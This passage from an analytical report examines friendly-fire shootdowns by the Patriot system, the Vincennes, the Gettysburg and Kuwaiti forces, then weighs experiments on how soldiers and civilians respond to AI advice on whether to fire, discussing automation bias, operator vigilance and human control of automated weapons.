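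Patriot's automation worked well for its main purpose, missile defense. The system engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board judged eight of those engagements successes and the ninth a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. A crew that distrusted every missile label would not have shot down either jet, but it might have let some of those nine missiles through.

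### Why monitoring failed

Hawley's team began its work after Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defence school, asked how to keep crews vigilant in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to stay vigilant in such a job. Automation leaves operators with less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch, and people struggle to stay alert for hours when nothing unusual happens.

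Operators who have only been watching also lose situation awareness. They are slower to notice when something goes wrong, and they have to work out what is happening before they can step in sensibly. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In its long-term form, operators lose manual control skills because they rarely use them. Hawley read Vane's "one minute of panic" as describing a Patriot crew scrambling to get back into the loop.

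Poor vigilance alone doesn't explain either shootdown very well. The crew that shot down the Tornado noticed the track, sent an IFF query and fired within the minute or less they had. Riggs reports that the batteries near Karbala were on high alert on the night of the second shootdown, after intelligence briefings had predicted heavy chemical missile attacks there. Both crews were paying attention but couldn't tell that the label was wrong.

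There is better evidence for a loss of situation awareness. The Tornado's battery had little idea what else was in the sky, and the tactical director in the F/A-18 case had lost track of what the battery would do once its launchers were ready. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

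The British board found that training taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to Hawley's 2007 report, people throughout the Patriot community were expected to trust it "without question". Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but this information didn't reach operator training. After 1991 the Army had also reduced its crews' experience and training.

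Riggs's account casts some doubt on the idea that crews trusted Patriot blindly. Soldiers in Kuwait saw false missile tracks before the invasion, and an officer wrote daily reports about them. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at the crew not to shoot, and soldiers said they had nearly brought down an F-18. Their battalion commander demanded an explanation from the company. The crews had doubts but no reliable way to tell a false track from a real one, and Raytheon's trainer couldn't reproduce the false tracks for practice. Riggs's sources say that White's F/A-18 appeared as a highly credible missile, unlike any false track the crew had seen. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks before the war, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

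### Whether the crews were really in control

Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Operators who can't judge whether a label is right will approve whatever the software proposes, and the result is the same as if they weren't there. He makes the point partly to criticise the US requirement for "positive human control" over such weapons. In 2017 he wrote that the requirement had existed for roughly 20 years without a clear definition. In his experience, developers and commanders assumed they met it if somebody was sitting at the console.

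The F/A-18 case shows that such control can mean little. The launchers were on standby, and an officer had to order them to ready, which the officer did. A human formally controlled the shot, but by Hawley's account nobody decided to fire. His 2007 report proposes a stricter test that requires soldiers to make the final decision and doesn't count uncritical acceptance of the machine's recommendation as one. This standard is better but harder to check, because careful and careless acceptance look alike.

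Hawley's claim is a good warning but too strong as a general description. The battery that spared the second F/A-18 belonged to the same Army and presumably had similar training, but it had more time and used it to check. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked a communications link as well as training, and even experts would have struggled to identify the jet without that link. A crew that doesn't understand its system can also be worse than no crew. The battery near Karbala had its launchers on standby and couldn't have fired without a human order, so the human added a kind of error that a fully automatic system can't make.

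The Army board proposed reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptors, but Hawley's charge of hindsight bias seems right. White's father said Navy officials had told him the missiles reached the jet less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch. In that time the tactical director would have had to realise that the battery had fired, doubt a track that three posts had confirmed, and order an abort. The data recorders were also broken, so it is hard to be sure what evidence the officer could see.

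Hawley's other defence, that the crews did what they had been trained to do, is weaker for the F/A-18 shootdown than for the Tornado. Central Command found that the Patriot crews in the F/A-18 case had broken the procedures for obtaining launch status, and an officer who orders launchers to ready ought to know what that order will do. But the mistake was easy to make, because an order that sounded like preparation was the last step before the system fired automatically. A reprimand might have made one officer more careful without changing how the system worked. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

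### When operators should step back

Hawley expects operators who try to control each engagement to be overwhelmed in a saturation attack, when many ballistic missiles arrive together, so he doesn't argue that people should approve every shot. For example, if 20 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the operator can approve only six. An operator who is nominally on the loop can cause the same failure by distrusting the automation and interrupting it too often, which Hawley describes as the flip side of trusting it too much.

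The Defense Science Board similarly thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation would be needed against heavy missile attacks. This operation was poorly suited to Iraq in 2003, where nine missiles arrived over 30 days and the sky was full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator control, but it also expected future wars to combine missile and air defence. A crew might then face a saturation attack while friendly jets were flying home, and neither of Patriot's two modes would suit that well. Hawley wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system and when to look closer, which requires controls that let them intervene in one engagement without slowing the others.

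### What changed afterwards

The first response was to withdraw Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, did this after the second shootdown and required specific permission from its controller for each shot. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often no time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands. The policy did no harm, but only because Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to engage. The Air Force still held engagement authority when Hawley wrote in 2017, and *Meaning-less Human Control*, a later study of air defence systems, also describes the restriction as continuing.

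The Army then gave crews a better way to prevent automatic shots than putting launchers on standby. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to an engagement. Like standby, it blocks automatic shots, but it makes firing a separate decision, so readying the launchers should not be enough to authorise a shot.

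Other changes dealt with what the crew knew. The Army tested a Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters, which would take over firing decisions from the two people in a battery's control van and give the decision makers a wider view of the airspace. The commander-in-chief who reviewed the British inquiry recommended that every aircraft confirm its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence was carrying out these recommendations by May 2004. They might well have saved the Tornado without making the Patriot crew any better at overriding the system's software.

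The Army also accepted that Patriot could be wrong and taught crews to question its labels, although Hawley thought their training was still too short. Hawley said mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of new software and the Fire Coordination Center. He reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events were unscripted and crews faced situations they hadn't trained for.

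## Mistaken shootdowns from the Vincennes to Kuwait in 2026

Too much trust in machines is a common explanation for mistaken shootdowns, and it fits parts of the 2003 Patriot cases. Three other incidents test how widely that explanation applies. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner although data in the ship's computer cast doubt on whether the plane was attacking. In 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American jet while its crew relied on equipment they didn't know was faulty. In 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American jets, and the cause is still not public.

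### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai with about 290 people on board. The flight left from Bandar Abbas, an airfield Iran's air force also used. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that combines long-range radar with computers that track many aircraft at once and guide the ship's missiles.

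The official inquiry, Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. The tapes recorded what the computers held and most of the buttons that operators pressed. They give this sequence, in Greenwich Mean Time:

- 06:47: The radar picked up the aircraft 47 nautical miles away. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for aircraft coming from Iran. The identification supervisor checked the airline schedules, but the flight had left 27 minutes late.
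- 06:49: The ship began radio warnings. Nobody answered, probably because the pilot was busy with the climb and with air traffic control.
- 06:50: The identification supervisor reported an IFF code that Iranian F-14 fighters had used. Another operator tagged the track as an F-14 on the large display.
- 06:51: The ship told its regional commander that it would fire at 20 miles. He agreed but told it to warn the aircraft first. An officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him.
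- 06:52: The aircraft came within 20 miles. Rogers held fire because the ship had detected no electronic emissions from a fighter.
- 06:53: At about 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator, who passed track information around the control room, began reporting that the aircraft was descending. The computer showed it at about 11,000 feet and climbing.
- 06:54: Rogers turned the firing key. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner 21 seconds after that, at 13,500 feet.

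A person had to authorise the shot, and the process was clumsy. In the last two minutes an operator pressed one request button more than 20 times while an inexperienced officer struggled to complete the sequence. The delay gave the crew a little more time but no new information about the aircraft.

### What Aegis showed and what it didn't

The F-14 code probably came from another aircraft. The ship's IFF device received replies from a particular area, which didn't automatically follow the aircraft an operator had selected. The supervisor left that area over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the device could have picked up a reply from a military aircraft parked at the airfield.

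The main Aegis computer never linked the military code to the airliner. It held only the Mode III code 6760, which the control tower had assigned to the flight. Civilian and military aircraft can both send Mode III codes, so this was weak evidence that the aircraft was harmless.

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing after take-off, and that the crew failed to recognise this. The inquiry supports the claim about climbing but not the one about identification. In an endorsement attached to Fogarty's report, Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. The ship's radar operators couldn't tell how large a contact was. The crew assigned the track its only identities, first "assumed enemy" and then F-14.

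Correct altitude data are evidence of what an aircraft is doing, but they don't establish what it is, since a fighter can climb too. Aegis had not recognised the aircraft as an airliner. If it had, the obvious remedy would be to give the computer more authority. An automatic system that used the crew's labels would have been tracking an assumed enemy that was closing on the ship and ignoring warnings, and whether it fired would have depended on the criteria people had set.

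Fogarty concluded that Rogers "might not have engaged" if Aegis had been his only source of tactical information. Relying more on the machine's data, and less on what people said about it, could therefore have saved the airliner. But this wasn't a clear case of algorithm aversion, because Aegis gave the crew no recommendation to reject. The crew also relied too heavily on one machine reading, the stray IFF code, while overlooking another.

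### How expectation and stress changed the altitude

The large displays couldn't show altitude in real time, and Rogers had his own display set to the gunboat battle. He heard the altitude from his air-warfare adviser, who had heard it from the tactical information coordinator. The adviser could have checked it on the console in front of him but didn't. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", and that he had no reason to doubt colleagues who had been reliable before. Like the adviser, Rogers trusted people more than the machine, and he left the consoles to operators he considered better trained to read them.

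The inquiry never established why the coordinator reported a descent. He may have misread his console, or called out the shrinking distance to the aircraft, which others mistook for its altitude. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they already believe. The coordinator was sure that an F-14 was attacking and worried that the gunboats were distracting his superiors. He repeated his warnings whenever there was a break in the talk on the internal circuit, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, but they may have got the idea from him.

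The Vincennes crew had some reason to expect an F-14. Iran had moved some to Bandar Abbas the week before, and US intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Iranian fighters had flown 25 two-aircraft patrols from there in the first half of June. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the Stark, the year before. But more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, and Iran had rarely used fighters against ships since 1986.

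It was also hard to think in the control room. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, so the Vincennes turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other. The turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks.

The frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, provides a rough comparison. Its captain had heard the Vincennes report an F-14 but judged the aircraft no threat. He saw that it was at 11,000 feet, knew of no fighter emissions, and considered past Iranian behaviour and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Some of his sailors thought it was taking pilgrims to Mecca. But his position was much easier, since he wasn't fighting gunboats and the aircraft wasn't heading for his ship.

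Reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably wasn't, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. He also doubted that the F-14 label had mattered, since the ship would have treated an "assumed hostile" aircraft the same way. If Crowe was right, the standing order to presume that aircraft from Iran were enemies did more harm than any misreading of Aegis, because it meant the crew needed proof that the airliner was harmless. Crist had the order corrected.

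Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large displays, find a way to make the IFF device follow the selected aircraft, and have crews practise among simulated airliners. The two equipment changes would reduce the need for an operator under fire to remember which screen or setting to check.

The inquiry also showed how unreliable a crew's memory can be. Several people remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet, but it was at that height only while falling, 33 seconds after the missiles hit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the airliner was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and outside its usual air corridor. The tapes showed that it was inside the corridor and climbing.

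### The Gettysburg and a fault nobody passed on

In December 2024 the Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, directed air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking ships there with drones and missiles. The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation a year later, and Air Force Times describes the sequence of events on 21 December, with times again in Greenwich Mean Time.

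American jets took off at about 17:00 to strike Houthi targets. From about 18:00 until just after 21:00, the Gettysburg lost Link 16, a data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The Houthis retaliated sooner than expected, so commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors with concerns. As the jets came back to land, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people on the Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had already landed.

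The ship also changed watch while jets were still returning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the incoming operators didn't know the IFF equipment was malfunctioning. They saw the returning jets as unknown contacts, even though other information should have marked the jets as friendly.

At 23:25 the Gettysburg's crew fired at an F/A-18 they had mistaken for an anti-ship cruise missile. The jet's two aviators watched the interceptor launch and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit. The strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on the supposed missile, and someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio.

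About a minute after the first launch, the ship fired at a second F/A-18. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the pilot switched on his afterburners and decided to wait one more second before ejecting. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. The ship had also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it.

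The battle watch captain, a duty officer who could have stopped the firing, did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that people on the Gettysburg ignored or didn't hear calls to stop. An order could hardly have saved the first jet, because the first sign of a mistake came after the launch. It might have prevented the second launch only if it had arrived within about a minute.

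The Washington Times says the second missile "deactivated before impact". If someone on the ship deactivated it, that was a successful override, but neither the aircrew's account nor the Navy's public summary mentions anyone doing so.

### Technical and human failures on the Gettysburg

The IFF equipment failed intermittently. It sometimes displayed old information or failed to match its data with the ship's other tracking data. Link 16 had been dropping out for weeks. The ship's own radar had reduced coverage until shortly before the shots because a helicopter was landing, and a radar plane overhead also had radar trouble. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF software problem also affected other ships, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million fixing Aegis deficiencies since the incident.

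But several operators knew that the IFF equipment was unreliable, and the new watch didn't. As the earlier IFF calculation showed, a missing reply is strong evidence only if the equipment can receive one. Telling the new watch about the fault would have taken a few seconds and was the easiest of the missed chances to prevent the shootdown. The warning might not have prevented it, because the operators also thought that all the friendly jets had landed.

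The Navy had long known that crews could misread a missing reply. A 1991 training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warns that IFF equipment may be malfunctioning and advises getting as many other units as possible to look at the contact. It also says that if time is short and no correct reply comes, the crew must assume the contact is an enemy. This second instruction is dangerous if the crew doesn't know its equipment is broken.

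According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, investigators criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. They also wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Teaching the crew to distrust Aegis in general could have been risky, since real missiles were also coming at the ships. But the crew did not know that IFF and Link 16 specifically had become unreliable.

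U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: too little integrated training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion in the strike group. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly, and stepping in if necessary, when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. The officer on the Vincennes who said "possible COMAIR" spoke up, but a raised hand ended the discussion.

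The training problem was partly a lack of time together. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had rejoined it about three days before the shootdown. Its crew took no part in planning that day's strikes, and the air defence plan didn't reach every unit involved. One strike group official complained that the ships had never sailed together long enough to learn what didn't work and try something else. More practice together would probably have made the watch quicker to ask the carrier which jets were still in the air. The Navy has since started 15 training initiatives, but it hasn't shown that they would prevent another such shootdown.

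The investigation put most of the blame on the captain. It found that his decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, including information that he and his team had failed to put together. It also found that he could have understood and reduced the ship's equipment and training problems beforehand. Fogarty had been more lenient with Rogers. He judged Rogers mainly on what his crew had told him and found that he had acted prudently. If Fogarty had applied the later standard, the correct altitude on the Vincennes's consoles would have counted against Rogers.

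Leadership above the ship was also responsible for the Gettysburg's condition. Vice Admiral Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk the strike group had accumulated from poor equipment and limited proficiency.

### Kuwait, March 2026

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait shortly after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March (still 1 March in Washington), the third day of the US war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. The statement didn't name a weapon and said the cause was under investigation.

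The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 might have shot down the F-15Es, though many people had taken "air defenses" to mean a Patriot battery. The Journal based its report on three people familiar with the first accounts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* also cited unnamed sources who pointed to at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, and Central Command declined to comment. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* described reports that a single jet had fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones.

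These reports make the F/A-18 the more likely explanation, but they may all come from the same few early accounts. The first account of the Vincennes shootdown was false, which is a good reason to be cautious about early accounts here.

*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported in September that the Congressional Research Service counted the three jets as friendly-fire losses. That confirms the incident was friendly fire, but not who fired or why. CENTCOM's statement of 2 March appears to be the latest official account of the cause, and it doesn't mention automation.

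New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked the Kuwait shootdowns to the dispute over fully automated weapons, but said the cause might be software, human error or both. It presented no evidence that AI was involved. Even proof that a Patriot had fired wouldn't show that its automation was to blame, because Patriot crews can choose to authorise each shot themselves.

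The magazine usefully asked whether all three F-15Es failed to answer an IFF query. Three separate transponder failures at the same moment would be a remarkable coincidence, so a shared cause is more plausible, such as faulty IFF equipment on the shooter's side, wrong codes, or a failure to tell the shooter that American jets were nearby. If one pilot fired all three missiles, a single mistaken belief could also explain all three losses.

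Another case occurred in the same war on 4 December 2026, when an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) reports that the military blamed "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. That phrase leaves unclear whether a person or a system chose the wrong target.

| Case | What the system showed | What the crew believed | What could have stopped the shot |
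|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a Mode III code, which the crew had labelled an assumed enemy and then an F-14. A separate IFF device showed a stray military code. | An Iranian F-14 was descending to attack. | The adviser checking the altitude on his own console, or standing orders that didn't presume aircraft from Iran were hostile |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Returning jets appeared as unknown contacts while IFF and Link 16 were unreliable. | All friendly aircraft had landed, the equipment worked, and the contacts were cruise missiles. | A warning about the IFF fault at the change of watch, or a check with the carrier on which jets were still flying. For the second jet, an immediate cease-fire order. |
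| Kuwait, 2026 | Not public | Not public. Unofficial reports describe a pilot responding to Iranian drones. | Unknown until an official account establishes who fired and what information they had |

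## How soldiers respond to AI advice on whether to shoot

Unlike shootdown investigations, experiments can measure how often people follow a machine's bad advice, as long as the researchers know which advice was bad. Recent experiments on decisions to shoot seem to contradict each other. Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from AI, and Australian trainee officers appeared to ignore AI labels on a weapon's video feed. But American civilians usually changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them, even though its advice was random.

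### Israeli personnel and the source of a target

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky ran the largest of these studies, *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, July 2026). They built a replica of a military's decision-support system for targeting, then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants considered simulated strikes in which the intelligence about the target came from either AI or human analysts.

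*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from AI. This preference was strongest when the strike would cause heavy harm to civilians and their property. More detailed information "eliminated the gap", though the paper's abstract states only that explanations reduced the aversion to AI. Both statements could be true if the remaining gap was too small to detect.

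A reader commenting on *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, says that both experiments compared AI with human analysts and that the second added three pieces of source data to each scenario. If so, the evidence that source data closed the gap comes from comparing one experiment with the other, which is weaker than randomly assigning people in the same experiment to see the data or not.

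Shereshevsky concludes that the study found no evidence of automation bias, but stresses that it is a single study with clear limitations. He is challenging a common assumption among legal and ethical scholars that people will approve whatever targeting software recommends without scrutiny. The study is evidence against one version of that assumption, that people defer to a machine more than they would to a person.

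The University of Haifa study probably can't show how often soldiers follow a machine's mistakes. Its project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, presents the design as a comparison between sources of intelligence. Neither the description nor Shereshevsky's summary mentions any deliberately wrong advice. Without some, researchers can't tell whether soldiers were right to accept or reject a recommendation.

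An approval rate doesn't show whether officers are rejecting the right strikes. Suppose software proposes 100 strikes, 20 of them on the wrong target, and officers approve 70. They might have rejected all 20 bad strikes and 10 good ones, or approved all 20 bad strikes and rejected 30 good ones. In either case, the approval rate could be lower than the rate for strikes that human analysts propose. Approval also depends on how keen people are to strike at all. According to the reader on Schneier's blog, approval was higher among men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary.

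Preferring human analysts counts as algorithm aversion only if participants had good reason to think the software was at least as accurate as the analysts. If they didn't know how accurate it was, it would be sensible to ask for more evidence before approving its targets.

The gap could be larger at high collateral damage even if people trust AI just as much when more civilians are at risk. Suppose an officer thinks a target is 90% likely to be genuine if an analyst proposed it and 85% likely if software did. For a strike that would harm few bystanders, the officer might require 70% confidence and approve both targets. For one that would harm many, the officer might require 88% and approve only the analyst's target. The officer trusts the software five points less in both cases, but this changes the decision only when the strike would harm many bystanders.

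*Black Box Warfare* mentions reports that operators approved targets from Israel's Lavender system in as little as 20 seconds, although Fortune (2024) reported that the Israeli military denies using AI to identify terrorist operatives. An experiment that gives people time to think can't establish what crews do when commanders want targets quickly.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

An Australian experiment did include wrong advice. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each trainee played a gunner using a remotely controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. An unknown person appeared in each of 12 video clips, which lasted about 20 seconds, and the trainee could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking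 a mouse.

The person carried a rifle or a camera in one series of clips, and a gun or a phone in the other. The researchers also varied the person's clothing in the first series and gender in the second. Some clips had no labels, while others had boxes and captions like those object-recognition software adds to video, which could be right or wrong. The rules of engagement allowed a shot only after positive identification of hostile intent, so each clip had a correct answer.

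Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the correct decision. The object the person carried mattered far more. In the sharper version of the first series, trainees did much worse when the person held a camera. If the statistical model is a standard logit, as is usual in this kind of analysis, its estimates imply that trainees were right about 93% of the time with rifles but only about 29% with cameras, meaning they shot most of the people holding cameras.

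A correct label could therefore have helped a lot in that series, but its estimated effect was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.21. Even at the top of the usual 95% range, correct labels would have raised correct decisions about cameras from 29% to only about 39%. That is fairly good evidence that the labels didn't keep trainees from making their main mistake.

The second series is much less informative. Trainees made the correct decision about 95% of the time in the sharper version, which left few errors for labels to prevent or cause. The estimate for correct labels was 0.44, with a standard error of 0.39, so correct labels could have cut errors by about two-thirds or raised them by about a third. The researchers divided the experiment's 972 decisions among four models, and with so little data, a lack of statistical significance doesn't show that labels have no effect.

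Dobos and colleagues suggest that trainees may have discounted the labels because the briefing warned that they could be wrong. They also suggest that people prefer what they can see for themselves to information from an unfamiliar system. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the warning or the trainees' familiarity with the software, so it can't separate them.

Ignoring the labels was also reasonable, because they were wrong as often as they were right across the set of clips, which made a label about as informative as a coin toss. A trainee who ignored a correct "camera" label and fired made a terrible decision, but one who followed every label would have made mistakes in other clips. The result doesn't show that trainees would ignore software that was right 95% of the time, particularly if they had used it for months and seen it succeed.

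### A robot that guessed

American civilians received equally uninformative advice and often followed it. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments presented as a drone warfare simulation. The first had 135 university undergraduates and the second had 423 American adults online.

In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. Each photograph had a symbol marking the people there as enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had shown enemies or allies. They gave an answer, rated their confidence and heard the robot's opinion. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed in half the rounds, regardless of whether the participant was right.

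| When the robot disagreed | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants changed their identification | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Participants reversed the decision to kill or withdraw that their first answer implied | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct identifications (initial accuracy across all rounds) | 53.8% (72.1%) | 41.3% (65.0%) |

When the robot agreed, participants kept their answer at least about 98% of the time. The losses of 18 and 24 percentage points therefore apply only to rounds where the robot disagreed, and the loss over all rounds was about half as large. Some switches corrected mistakes, because the robot's random advice was sometimes right. Participants were more likely to switch when their first answer had been wrong, so they exercised some judgement.

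Switching also made sense given what participants believed. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. When two people disagree about a question with two possible answers, it is usually sensible to go with whoever is more often right. But participants had little reason to think the robot was right more often than they were. It had told them it could process such images but could make mistakes, and it was programmed to agree with them in a practice round. Participants never learned whether their answers or the robot's were correct.

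The robot's human appearance explains little of the result. A physically present robot was no more persuasive than one projected on a screen. In the second experiment, participants changed their identification 67.9% of the time when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65.1% of the time when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. A text box is much closer than a humanoid to what a soldier would see on a targeting console.

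The second experiment repeated the main result of the first with a larger and more varied group, although the same team ran both. Neither experiment recruited soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a trained crew would follow a bad recommendation. The experiments do show that people who are unsure may still follow an adviser most of the time, even when they know it can be wrong.

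### Why the answers differ

| | *Black Box Warfare* | Dobos and colleagues | Holbrook and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | 81 Australian trainee officers | 558 American civilians in two experiments |
| AI output | Intelligence supporting a strike | Labels on objects in a video | A verdict of enemy or ally |
| Accuracy of that output | The summaries mention no planted errors | As many scenarios with wrong labels as right ones | Random |
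| What participants could check | Information about the strike, with source data in one experiment | The person, visible in the crosshair | Their memory of a symbol that had disappeared |
| Outcome | Approval of AI-sourced and human-sourced strikes | Correct decisions to shoot or hold fire | Changes of mind after disagreement |

The Australians and the Americans most likely responded differently because of what they could see when they decided. The Australian trainees could look at the person's hands, while the American participants had to remember an image shown for less than a second among seven others. Holbrook and colleagues had tested the images beforehand to make sure that people would be neither very certain nor very uncertain. Participants who kept their answers after the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of about 66 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with about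 49 for those who switched.

An air defence operator's situation can resemble either experiment. A gunner with a clear video feed can check the system's label against the image. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had a track on a screen, no IFF reply and no view of the aircraft, which made it much harder to find a reason to reject the label. Operators most need advice when they are uncertain, so a system can have the most influence when they are least able to catch its errors.

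Visible evidence doesn't always stop people from following bad advice, though. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 flight simulator study in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that wasn't on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots complied, even though cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. Only a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. The pilots had the expertise to judge the advice, but they had to consult the indicators during an emergency, while the Australian trainees were already looking at the person they had to judge.

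The form of the advice probably mattered too. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research finding that automation bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of just supporting the user's analysis. The Australian labels identified objects and left the trainee to decide whether the person was hostile. The American robot answered the same question the participant had to answer, then repeated its agreement or disagreement just before the decision to fire. The label "rifle" might have little influence on a gunner who would follow the message "hostile, engage".

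Warnings can't explain the whole difference, because both groups received one. Dobos and colleagues told trainees that labels could be incorrect, and the American participants heard from the robot that it was fallible and that the final decision was theirs. Such general warnings don't identify which outputs to doubt. Unlike the trainees, who could see which labels were wrong, the Americans had no way to tell which of the robot's verdicts were wrong.

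The Israeli and American results don't contradict each other, because the Americans had no human adviser to compare with the robot. They might have changed their minds even more often for a human analyst. Israeli personnel might prefer human intelligence and still approve most of the bad targets that software proposed. People can prefer one source over another whether they rely on advice too much or too little overall. Kahn and colleagues, whose West Point experiment could measure both, found the cadets better calibrated than the general public.

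The effect of the stakes is less clear. Dobos and colleagues describe a theory called moral buffering, in which people hand a difficult decision to a machine to feel less guilty if it goes badly. If this were the main influence, Israeli personnel should have been more willing to approve AI-sourced strikes when many civilians might die, but they were more reluctant. The American participants were also more hesitant about choosing violence. They were less likely to change an identification from ally to enemy than from enemy to ally, although the instructions said that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths.

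That reluctance might make people more likely to reject a system's mistaken recommendations to strike, but it would also make them more likely to accept its error when it marks an attacker as harmless. The danger in these experiments was only simulated, though, and a gunner who expects to be killed by an unidentified attacker could easily favor shooting instead.

### Explanations and displayed source data

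Designers often propose that the software explain why it chose a target, in the hope that operators will accept its good recommendations and reject its bad ones. *Black Box Warfare* found that explanatory features reduced aversion to AI and, according to its abstract, encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations" of recommendations. But more thoughtful evaluations aren't necessarily more accurate, and operators could approve more recommendations without getting better at telling good ones from bad.

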